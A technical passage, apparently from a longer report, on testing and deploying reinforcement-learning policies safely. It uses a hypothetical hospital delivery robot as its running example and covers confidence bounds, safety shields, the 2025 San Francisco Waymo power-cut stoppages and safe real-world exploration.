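An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid when the number of runs is fixed in advance. An engineer who recalculates it every morning and deploys the candidate the first time the bound looks good has many chances to be misled. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) measured this problem in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. An ordinary 5% test, applied after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a false effect in about 35% of the surveys. A test designed for repeated checking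 did so in fewer than 5%.

Dejavu uses a bound of the second kind, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive from an imaginary game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each run that its weighted cost will be below the limit. After run n the wealth is

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λ(m − Yₙ))

where Yₙ is the run's weighted cost divided by its ceiling of 200, m is the limit on the same scale (5/200 = 0.025), and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If the candidate's real cost is at or above the limit, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The hospital can therefore look as often as it likes and deploy the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Playing the same game against every possible cost, and keeping the costs that the gambler has not yet ruled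 out, gives the upper bound itself.

A run of 1,000 steps leaves out whatever would have happened later. With γ = 0.99, the omitted steps can add at most 0.004 to the total, and the test includes that amount.

### One error budget for endless tests

The hospital will want to improve its robot more than once. If every test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe candidate, the chance of passing at least one can reach 100% after 20 tests. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k tests was at most twice the chance for one test. Thomas (2017) corrected this to k times in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

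Tangri and Calliess fix a total for the whole life of the system, 0.075 in their experiments, and divide it into shrinking shares. The first baseline gets 1/2 of the total, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, and these fractions add up to 1. The first baseline's share is 0.0375. Half of that, 0.01875, goes to the first candidate tested against the baseline. They reserve the other half for later candidates if the first is refused, in amounts of 0.0094, 0.0031, 0.0016 and so on.

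If a candidate passes, the error budget for its test moves to the first test against the next baseline. After one success at the first attempt, that next test gets 0.01875 plus two thirds of the second baseline's own share of 0.0125, or about 0.027. This reuse is valid because a test that passes a safe candidate has made no error and so has used none of the budget. If the candidate was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and errors in later tests do not count as further failures.

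The rule comes from *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019), where Tian and Ramdas found that it helps noticeably only when successes cluster early. In an unbroken series of successes, Dejavu's level rises towards about 0.048 instead of shrinking towards zero.

If a candidate is refused, the engineers can use the same logs to test the next one, provided they fix the error levels before they start logging and don't let the logs influence which candidate they train. The initial baseline must also be checked, and Tangri and Calliess allow a further 0.025 for this. Overall, the method guarantees a probability of at most 10% that any policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit.

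### How many runs a test takes

The number of runs depends mostly on the **slack**, the difference between the limit and the candidate's real cost. Suppose the candidate's real cost is 3, which leaves a slack of 2, and the weighted cost has a standard deviation of 3 from run to run. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least

2 ln(1/α) × max[(1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s]

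Here α is the test's error level, σ is the standard deviation and s is the slack. Γ is the ceiling on a run's weighted cost minus the limit, about 200 − 5 = 195, and κ is a correction close to 1 (1.013 for the hospital). The first term in the brackets is about 3.2 and the second is about 97.5, so the second sets the number of runs, which is about 775 with α = 0.01875.

This figure follows from the rules of the game. The gambler must not lose more than half the wealth on a run with the maximum weighted cost of 200, so the bet λ can't exceed about 0.513. The candidate's average on the rescaled range is 3/200 = 0.015, which is 0.01 below the limit, so even the largest bet increases the wealth by only about 0.5% per run. At that rate, the wealth takes about 775 runs to reach 1/0.01875 ≈ 53. The test is slow because a single run could in principle reach the maximum cost, which limits the bet,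 and the noise in the costs hardly matters.

For a gambler who knows the slack and the standard deviation and always places the same well-chosen bet, the expected number is at most about 1,560. Dejavu runs without either value and adjusts its bets as it goes. The lower bound still applies, but Tangri and Calliess do not work out how far above it Dejavu ends up. Reducing the slack from 2 to 1 doubles both figures.

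At ten steps a second, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds, so 775 runs amount to about 22 hours of driving. A tenfold stricter error level would raise the minimum number of runs by only 58%, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the level. The clip, which allows weights of up to 2, has a larger effect and roughly doubles the minimum. If the candidate behaved exactly like the baseline, all the weights would be 1, the ceiling would be 100 and the minimum would be about 380 runs.

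Using the simulator's cost predictions to reduce the noise doesn't help here. Tangri and Calliess found that it would triple the width of the range in which a run's score can fall. For the hospital, that would about double the minimum again.

A candidate with no slack can pass only by error, and one with very little may use up the whole data allowance. Dejavu therefore rejects a candidate early when the wealth is growing too slowly to reach its target in time. This rule rejects some acceptable candidates, but it doesn't cause any unsafe ones to pass.

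### Three benchmarks, all simulated

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. In every task, a second simulator with altered physics stood in for the real world.

| Task | What incurs cost | Limit | How the stand-in for reality differed | Retained mass | Average steps of data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, equal or lower mass and damping | 0.80 | 9.57 million |
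| Robot driving to a goal | Entering a hazard zone or touching a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, altered mass, less damping, commands one step late | 0.92 | 8.65 million |
| Crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.98 | 0.80 million |

Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learned directly in the environment that stood in for the real world, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the safety limit. SPiDR, which adds a pessimism penalty during training and deploys policies without testing them first, stayed safe but earned less than Dejavu. The 2015 method was also safe but barely improved on its starting policy.

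The comparison is not entirely even. SPiDR needed no logged data, but the researchers tuned its penalty for each task with trial deployments that they left out of the count. The 2015 method had no simulator and had to find its candidates using a fifth of the logged data, so its poor progress doesn't show that its safety test is worse. Dejavu's advantage also required 9.57 million logged steps, which at ten steps a second is about eleven days of continuous driving for one robot.

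Twenty runs are too few to confirm an error rate of 10%. Even if none of the 20 had deployed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 14%. The retained mass is a bigger concern because it was below 1 on every task, which means the clip took effect and the theorem's assumption failed. In the worst case, a retained mass of 0.80 throughout a run could make the estimated cost too low by 20, on a task with a limit of 5. The researchers measured the deployed policies directly and found them safe, but the theorem alone did not ensure that.

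The stand-in environments also suited the method in ways a hospital would not, because every run started afresh, the physics stayed fixed, and no people were involved.

### Does the simulator's quality matter?

Tangri and Calliess claim that the simulator's quality affects only how much real data the test needs, not its safety guarantee. The claim has a sound basis because the test uses real costs and the two policies' own probabilities, with no simulated quantities. A candidate from a very poor simulator should therefore fail the test.

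A good simulator reduces the data needed for the test. If the candidate's simulated cost is 2 and the simulator's error per step is 0.0001, the simulation lemma limits the real cost to about 3, which guarantees a slack of about 2. With an error of 0.001, the lemma guarantees no slack, and the engineers may spend weeks logging data for a candidate that can't pass.

But the guarantee depends on the weights staying below the clip, and the simulator affects whether they do. To keep the candidate close to the baseline, Tangri and Calliess penalize it in training for choosing actions with different probabilities, but they calculate this penalty on simulated states. If situations arise on the real ward that don't occur in the simulator, the two policies may differ much more there, and clipping then removes part of the candidate's cost from the estimate. A poor simulator can therefore weaken the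 guarantee, although the retained mass should give some warning.

Modest differences between the two policies accumulate over a run. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate chooses between them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After 100 steps, a typical weight is about 0.13, and a few runs have weights large enough to bring the average to about 1. Clipping the weights at 2 cuts those large weights and leaves only about 43% of the total.

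The test fails completely when a candidate does something the baseline never does. For example, the baseline might never overtake a patient in a corridor, while the candidate often does. If the candidate's real cost is 9, of which 6 comes from overtaking, the estimate settles at 3, the cost of everything else, because the logs contain no overtaking to reweight. More data only make the hospital more confident in the wrong number, and the unsafe candidate passes as easily as a safe one with a real cost of 3.

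*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that, for single decisions, the estimate's error equals the expected result of the actions that the old policy never takes. Thomas and colleagues note that the estimate is then too low. Underestimating a reward only means rejecting some good policies, but underestimating harm can mean approving dangerous ones.

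The baseline must also take the action often enough relative to the candidate. If the baseline overtakes at one opportunity in 10,000 and the candidate at one in ten, the correct weight is 1,000. Clipping that weight to 2 removes 99.8% of the harm of overtaking from the estimate.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, examine three remedies: forbid the actions that are missing from the logs, restrict the set of policies, or extrapolate the results of the missing actions. Extrapolation needs a model, and the model's errors would affect the test. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict the policy. They use data from a safe policy to set a maximum ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the safe policy's, and they enforce it each time the system acts. The new policy therefore cannot take an action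 that the safe policy never takes. They tested the method on choosing which data a learning system should collect next and on designing biological molecules. They did not test it on robots that take a thousand steps, over which the ratios multiply.

This is awkward for a hospital whose current controller always responds to the same readings in the same way, because that controller gives every alternative action a probability of zero. To use Dejavu, the engineers would first have to make it act a little at random around patients, which would bring back a small amount of the exploration that the simulator was supposed to replace.

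### What the logs cannot represent

The 775 runs must be independent, but runs from 22 consecutive hours of driving on one ward would not be. Neighbouring runs share the same patients, staff and wet floor, so they contain less information than the formula assumes. The ward must also stay as it was during logging. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when conditions change, and Tangri and Calliess leave changing conditions and continuous operation to future work. A new policy may itself change conditions if patients who are used to a slow robot don't expect a faster one.

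If an engineer notices in the logs that the real brakes are weak, corrects the simulator and trains a new candidate, the logs have influenced that candidate, so testing it on the same logs is no longer valid. The hospital needs one set of logs for improving the simulator and another for the test.

The procedure does not correct errors in the cost function. A child that the scanner misses and a blocked door that the designers never counted as a cost are both logged as a cost of 0, which remains 0 whatever weight it is given.

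Severe injuries are absent from the logs because a safe baseline hardly ever causes them. The hospital could add a second test that counts injuries, with a limit of one per million runs. If a run can include at most one injury, the clip is still 2, and the logs contain no injuries, the gambler's wealth would grow so slowly that the candidate would need about 16 million runs to pass at the same error level. All ten robots would have to drive continuously for about five years to complete that many runs.

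## Limiting what the policy may do once deployed

A candidate policy can pass its test and still crush a patient once in several million runs. Engineers therefore add external restrictions that apply regardless of what the policy has learned. Each restriction depends on something that can itself fail, such as a sensor or a phone line.

### What each restriction can catch

The simplest restriction is to narrow the system's **operating domain**, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may act. The hospital could keep its robot off the children's ward and away from freshly mopped floors. This removes dangers that people can identify in advance, even ones the simulator models incorrectly, but a person or a monitor has to detect when conditions leave the domain. A fire drill, for example, starts without warning, so it would help to connect the robot to the fire alarm.

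Regulators also set operating domains. The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify 50,000 miles of testing throughout the intended domain. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. A regulator can shrink a domain later. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, off the freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

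Caps on speed and force reduce the damage from unforeseen errors. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so a 100 kg robot carries 50 joules at 1 metre per second but 12.5 joules at half that speed. A speed cap works even when the robot's scanner misses a person. A slow robot can still crush someone against a bed, so the force of its motors needs a separate cap.

A shield overrides the policy's action when it predicts danger. It can catch a single bad action in ordinary conditions, such as cutting a corner too closely. A novelty detector compares the current sensor readings with those from training and switches to cautious behaviour when they differ too much. It might react to smoke in a corridor, but it would miss a child below the scanner's beam, because the reading is the same as for an empty floor.

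The shield and the detector both need a **fallback manoeuvre**, such as braking or pulling over to the wall. The robot can also call a person for help, but this works only if it detects that it can't handle the situation, the connection holds, and somebody is free to answer.

### Two policies and a learned safety value

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, built a shield for a four-legged robot that uses a camera to navigate furnished rooms. They trained a performance policy to reach the target and a backup policy only to avoid obstacles. The backup policy moves the robot at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.5 to 1 for the performance policy, and never brings it to a stop.

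The shield decides between them using a learned safety value, Q. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative while the robot is clear of obstacles and zero or more in a collision, for example minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. For an observation *o* and a proposed action *a*, training makes Q satisfy

Q(o,a) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·max{ g(s), min Q(o′,a′) }

where *o′* is the next observation and the minimum is over the next actions *a′*. The researchers start γ at 0.8 and raise it towards 1 during training. At 1, the first term vanishes and Q is the highest value that g will reach from now on, if the robot takes the proposed action and then always the safest one available.

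Suppose the robot's proposed action would take it past a patient at distances of 60, 30, 8 and 20 cm, even with the safest steering afterwards. In metres, g would be −0.60, −0.30, −0.08 and −0.20, so their maximum, Q, is −0.08. With a threshold of −0.10, the shield takes over because the closest approach would be under 10 cm. Using the maximum keeps this approach visible even among a thousand uneventful steps, which could obscure it in the hospital's total cost.

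Earlier shields of this kind learned only from whether a collision happened. A distance measurement gives the robot information at every step, so it can also learn from near misses. Hsu and colleagues report 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than these earlier methods during the second stage of training, and 26% to 54% fewer in later tests, depending on the type of room.

The two policies learn together. At first, the backup policy tends to choose the actions, and the shield is mostly off because it has not yet learned what is dangerous. Over time, the performance policy takes over and the shield becomes active. The performance policy therefore adapts to being overridden during training, unlike a policy that first runs under safety limits on the real robot.

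### The laboratory stage and its guarantee

Hsu and colleagues add a stage between simulation and reality that they call Lab, modelled on the test tracks that car makers use. The robot first trains in 500 simulated rooms with random furniture. It then practises in the Lab, which has 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts, and the shield is always on. In their study the Lab was also a simulation, because they could not furnish hundreds of real rooms.

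Each policy has an extra random input that selects a style of route. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods based on such safety values, calls these styles learned skills. The Lab stage changes only how often each style is selected and does not change the two trained networks. In the simpler test rooms, skipping the Lab stage raised the share of unsuccessful runs by 8% to 16%.

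Limiting the adjustment in this way makes a guarantee possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

real rate ≥ Lab rate − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

where the rate can be that of safe runs or of successful ones, N is the number of Lab rooms, and KL measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution of styles. With δ = 0.01 and no movement at all, the subtraction is about 0.07 for 1,000 rooms and 0.20 for 100, which explains the need for so many. (The researchers use a slightly tighter version of the formula.)

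For the realistic rooms, the guarantee was that at least 70.8% of runs would avoid a collision. This allows collisions in up to 29.2% of runs, far too many for a hospital. The guarantee also averages over rooms, so one ward could be much worse than the rest. Tangri and Calliess describe this approach and their own test, which uses logs from the actual deployment site, as complementary.

The proof assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Since the Lab was simulated, this means assuming there is no reality gap. Hsu and colleagues tried to justify the assumption with realistic furniture and measurements of the real robot's movements. They argue that a certificate is still useful if the distribution shifts slightly, which may be true, but the 99% confidence would no longer hold.

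### Thirty runs in real rooms

The researchers then took the robot to ten places in a Princeton University building and ran each of three methods three times in each place. The table gives the share of runs that avoided a collision and the share that also reached the target.

| Method | Guaranteed safe | Safe in new simulated rooms | Safe in real rooms | Reached the target in real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
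| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Same kind of guarantee, no shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Earlier shield, trained on collisions only | none | 71.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The shielded robot reached the target in 23 of 30 runs, hit something in four and failed to finish three. If the runs were independent, four collisions in 30 would still be compatible with a true collision rate of 28%, so the results are consistent with the guarantee but don't show that the robot does much better. The advantage over having no shield is too large to attribute to chance.

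All three unfinished runs happened in one room, where the shield kept turning the robot away from the centre, possibly because of a cluttered row of desks. The robot got through when the researchers relaxed the threshold from −0.10 to −0.05. But in simulated tests of the realistic rooms, the average success rate was 67.8% at −0.05, 78.6% at −0.10 and 76.2% at the stricter −0.15. In one run at −0.15, the backup policy avoided an obstacle, steered away from the target and trapped the robot against a wall. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold to each place, which would require some experience of that place first.

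### When the shield shares the policy's errors

A shield adds less safety when it fails in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy misjudges one corner in 100 and the shield misses one misjudgement in 100. Only one corner in 10,000 goes wrong if the two fail for unrelated reasons. But if both learned in a simulator with the wrong friction, they fail at the same corners, and the rate may stay close to one in 100.

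Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes 0.2 seconds to react. In the simulator it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and stops in 0.7 m, so a shield with a 10 cm margin brakes when a patient is 0.8 m away. On the real, wet floor, the robot can brake only half as hard and needs 1.2 m to stop. The shield acts as it did in training, and the robot hits the patient at about 0.6 metres per second. Testing the shield in the same simulator would not reveal this failure, because the simulated robot always stops in time.

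A shield can fail to detect danger even without a reality gap. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a shield for a simulated hopping robot that was set to take over whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. At one level of disturbance, it raised the number of successes by 6.4% over 100 runs, but the success rate stayed below 99%. The researchers attribute this to the robot visiting states during use that were unlike those in the shield's training data. *Shield-Loco* (2026) reviews learned safety filters for legged robots and finds that they work well within their training conditions but are vulnerable outside them.

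Novelty detectors can have the same weakness. Hsu and colleagues point out that a detector trained on data to recognize unfamiliar situations may not work in surroundings it has not seen, which is where the robot needs it.

### Limits from physics and from measurement

The hospital can set some limits without the simulator. A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *b*, stops within

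*v·t + v²/(2b)*

Engineers can measure *t* and *b* on the real robot, fully loaded, on a wet floor and at the end of a shift. If the worst value of *b* is 0.5, they set the robot to start braking at 1.2 m plus a margin. They can also calculate a speed cap from the distance available for stopping. At a blind corner where the scanner can detect obstacles only 1 m ahead, the robot must stay below about 0.9 m/s to stop in time.

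These limits do not depend on how the simulator models friction, but they do depend on other assumptions. The 1.2 m is enough for a patient who stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers another 2.2 m while it stops, so the safe distance becomes 3.4 m.

A more elaborate approach computes a shield from an explicit model of the surroundings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this once, before any training, for small grid worlds with lava or a pursuer. In the pursuit game, the shield allows for the worst moves the pursuer could make, so the learner doesn't have to be caught to learn to avoid it. The software generates the model from the game itself, so the two match. Nobody can generate a model of a ward this way, and a robot that treated every visitor there as a pursuer would hardly move.

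*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) explains that traditional filters of this type assume a system known in advance, while how a four-legged robot moves depends on its walking policy. A filter made for one policy therefore doesn't readily protect another. The paper proposes a neural network, trained across many settings, that adapts to the robot's recent observations. This makes the filter more flexible but also makes it depend on training data again. For the hospital, a measured speed cap underneath a learned shield seems better, because the cap still limits the damage when the shield is wrong.

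### False alarms and stops per day

When a cautious policy makes an error, it tends to leave its task unfinished rather than do something unsafe. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a wheeled robot trained to be cautious. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in a matching laboratory, while its safety rate stayed at about 99%. An unfinished run does little harm in a laboratory, but a machine that stops on a road or in front of an operating theatre may itself be a danger.

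Even a very accurate shield stops a large fleet often:

false stops per day = machines × seconds in use × checks per second × false-alarm rate

This example uses a fleet of 4,000 cars, a size taken from Curry (2026), *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. If each car drove ten hours a day and ran ten checks a second, with one false alarm per million checks (all three figures are invented), the fleet would run 1.44 billion checks and make 1,440 needless stops a day. If each stop lasted two minutes, about five cars would be stopped needlessly at any moment of the ten-hour day. Cutting needless stops to ten a day would require a false-alarm rate of one in 144 million checks.

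At the same rate, the hospital's ten robots, running around the clock, would make about nine needless stops a day. If real danger arises once in ten million checks and the shield catches every case, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the shield would then miss more real dangers.

The formula counts each check separately, but one confusing scene can trigger alarms for several seconds. It also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether stops happen together. Nine stops spread over a day are a nuisance, but if all ten robots stop at once in the corridor to the emergency department, they block beds from getting through.

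### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but confirmation requests spiked and a backlog built up, leaving cars waiting while traffic collected behind them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

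A local newspaper, The Voice of San Francisco, reported further figures from a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's filing to its regulator listed 1,593 stoppages, and a spokesperson said that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The company had about 70 remote assistants. If all of them had been on duty and each request took a minute, they could have answered 70 requests a minute. If requests had arrived only slightly faster, at 80 a minute, 600 cars would have been waiting after an hour, and the latest would have waited almost nine minutes.

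The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the queue may also have made itself longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. A system that handles every car separately will do this badly. Smith adds that remote help is impossible if the power cut takes down the phone network, though Waymo blames the backlog.

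The stops delayed people who had nothing to do with the cars. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, stationary Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The SFCTA's count of at least three is consistent with that description, but a cost function that counted only collisions would have recorded none of them.

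Smith has long argued that standing still should not automatically count as a safe fallback. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has yet to reach a condition of minimal risk, and it needs to keep moving safely or get out of the way.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo explained at the hearing that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Both positions are reasonable for a single car, but with hundreds on the road, the company needed a fleet-wide rule set in advance.

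Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks on the cars' decisions. California also approved rules in April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow officials to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

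Similar problems followed. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events. In mid-November, several cars caused jams on flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service only after they were stuck (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, the company suspended all San Francisco service from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This took the cars off the streets before the rain could strand them, but left the city without the service during the pause.

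## Deciding whether the policy may keep learning in the real world

A cautious policy prevents accidents by avoiding situations that seem risky, but it then collects no data about them. Suppose the hospital's simulator makes the floor of a back corridor more slippery than it really is. The delivery robot learns in simulation to avoid the corridor, so it never measures the real floor and nobody discovers the mistake. If the simulator had made the floor less slippery than it is, the robot would have driven in and skidded, and its logs would have recorded the error. When all exploration happens in the simulator, errors that make a robot too cautious can therefore go uncorrected indefinitely.

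Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. Later research shows how much a policy can gain from it and how engineers can limit the resulting harm.

### Why the best simulated policy may be a poor explorer

Wagenmaker and colleagues study a simulator that has the same states, actions and rewards as the real environment, but whose next-state probabilities are wrong by up to ε (in total variation distance). A run lasts H steps and earns up to 1 per step. By a version of the simulation lemma, the simulator's best policy earns at most 2H²ε less in the real environment than the best possible policy there. With 20 steps and an error of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8 out of a possible 20. Engineers who can accept this loss can deploy the policy without any further learning in the real world.

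To do better, they might run that policy on the real robot, add a random action now and then, and learn from the results. The researchers prove that this can fail, using an example that works like a combination lock. The robot has two actions. The best strategy depends on what happens after one state near the end of the run, and the robot reaches that state only by choosing the first action every time. The simulator is wrong only about what follows that state. This error makes the policy that performs best in simulation keep choosing the second action.

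Even a robot acting entirely at random would choose the first action 19 times in a row only about once in 524,000 runs, and each further step doubles that number. Unless the number of real runs grows in proportion to 2^H, the expected loss stays at or above ε/32 in at least one of two real environments that fit the simulator equally well. This kind of learning therefore can't efficiently reduce the loss below a level set by the simulator's error.

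### Transferring policies that explore

Finishing a task can take very precise actions, while collecting useful data about it often takes much less precision. In the lock example, the simulator is accurate until the end, so it can train a policy that chooses the first action 19 times in a row. On the real robot, that policy reaches the deciding state on its first run. Wagenmaker and colleagues turn this into a general procedure, **exploration-policy transfer**:

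1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that between them cover all the features on which the simulated dynamics depend.
2. On the real robot, follow one of these policies up to a randomly chosen step, then act at random until the run ends. Spend half of the available runs this way.
3. Fit an estimate of future reward to the data by least squares, and derive a new policy from it.
4. Spend the remaining runs comparing the new policy with the best simulated one, and keep the better of the two.

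The random actions in step 2 are necessary because two environments can have nearly the same probabilities and still depend on different features, so a policy that covers the simulator's features may miss some of the real ones. The proof shows that the exploration policies bring the robot close to every real state that matters. The number of steps left to reach each state grows only logarithmically, so searching that distance at random takes few trials.

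With this procedure, the number of real runs that suffices grows in proportion to H¹⁶ divided by the eighth power of the acceptable loss. This is an exponential saving over 2^H, but only in long tasks, because H¹⁶ is larger than 2^H until H reaches about 108. The formula is an upper bound, so the procedure may need far fewer runs in practice.

The result also has demanding assumptions. In both environments, the next-state probabilities must depend on a limited number *d* of features, and some simulated policy must be able to reach each feature. The family of functions used in step 3 must be rich enough to represent future rewards. The simulator's error must be at most

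λ/(64dHA³)

where A is the number of actions and λ measures how easily the simulated robot reaches the least accessible feature. With 20 steps, two actions and two features, λ is at most 1/2, so the error can be no more than about 0.00002 per step. Few simulators of a hospital ward would qualify. The condition does have one attraction, which is that it stays the same however small a loss the engineers want, whereas direct transfer needs a better simulator for every improvement.

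The method worked on a real robot without any check of these conditions. A robot arm had to push a puck from the middle of a surface to its edge. The researchers trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps. A separate network was trained to identify the acting policy from the robot's state, and each policy earned reward for being identifiable as well as for progress at the task. This made the policies' behaviour varied but kept it near the puck. On the real arm, a learning algorithm trained on the data they collected and solved the task in all six repetitions. When the best simulated policy collected the data and continued training on it, it failed in all six, even though it had been trained with randomized friction in simulation. If the two approaches were equally likely to succeed, six successes and six failures would split this cleanly between them only about once in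 460 times.

Wagenmaker and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of real runs needed and imposed no safety constraint. Their theorem covers the number of runs but not any harm that happens during them. On a ward, a robot that followed their procedure would seek out unfamiliar situations, including some close to patients, and then act at random. The work is good evidence that a robot confined to the policy that did best in simulation can miss large improvements, but the hospital needs a different method to pursue them safely.

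### Handing control to a cautious policy

One such method is **guided safe exploration**. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues train a "guide" in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, then use it to protect a "student" that learns the real task. The guide's training includes costs but no task rewards, so engineers can reuse the guide for several tasks. The guide earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, which teaches it to roam widely within the cost limit.

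In the real task, the guide takes over once the student incurs a cost, as in the later experiments of Zubia and colleagues. The student also earns extra reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose. This reward counts for more while the student is breaking the limit and for less once it is safe.

A guide that is safe in the controlled environment is provably safe in the real task too, if the same behaviour leads to the same expected cost in both. This condition rules out any reality gap that affects safety. The experiments met it by design, because both environments were simulated. In three navigation tasks, each repeated ten times, the guide and student together stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method that did so used an expert policy already trained on the real task. The student broke the limit early in training when it acted without the guide,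 and it did not learn a safe and effective policy when the guide did all the acting.

The guide takes over only after the policy incurs its first cost. If the delivery robot gets too close to somebody for one time step, it uses up 1 of its allowance of 5 and the guide steers it away. But if the first cost is a serious injury, such as a crushed foot, the guide takes over too late to prevent it.

SOOPER, a method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), hands control earlier to a cautious policy trained beforehand. Before each action, it adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

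Suppose the delivery robot has accumulated a cost of 2 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, later costs are now multiplied by 0.366. If the pessimistic estimate of those costs is 6, the total is 2 + 0.366 × 6 = 4.2, and the robot may try the action. If the estimate is 9, the total is 5.3, and the cautious policy takes over.

SOOPER bases its estimates on several neural networks that learn the dynamics from real runs, and it adds a penalty to the cost where the networks disagree. When it plans the next run, it also adds a bonus to the reward in those places, so the robot seeks out uncertain situations as long as it can still retreat within the limit. This addresses the back corridor problem, because the robot would go a little way in, measure the floor, and go further next time if the measurements were good.

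Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every run's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is in fact safe, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the networks' uncertainty is estimated correctly. They also trained a real model race car to reach a target behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car met the cost limit throughout and ended up earning about twice the reward of its simulation-trained starting policy. But the car was reset after every run, and the guarantee covers only expected cost. A hospital would need learning without resets and constraints on particular states, both of which the researchers leave to future work.

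Every handover also depends on recognizing danger in time. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a learned model to check the next few steps and calls a recovery policy if they look unsafe. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) also used a recovery policy in *SLowRL*, but they defined the safe region for their four-legged robot by hand. They found that a boundary learned purely in simulation was often ineffective because it did not match the real robot's contact with the ground.

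### Starting with little force

Engineers can also limit the damage that a mistake would do, then relax the limit as mistakes become rarer. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, do this with the torque of a robot's motors. They assume that damage happens only in unsafe states and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the maximum torque T. If *p* is the probability of being in an unsafe state, the expected damage stays below a limit D as long as

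p × T ≤ D

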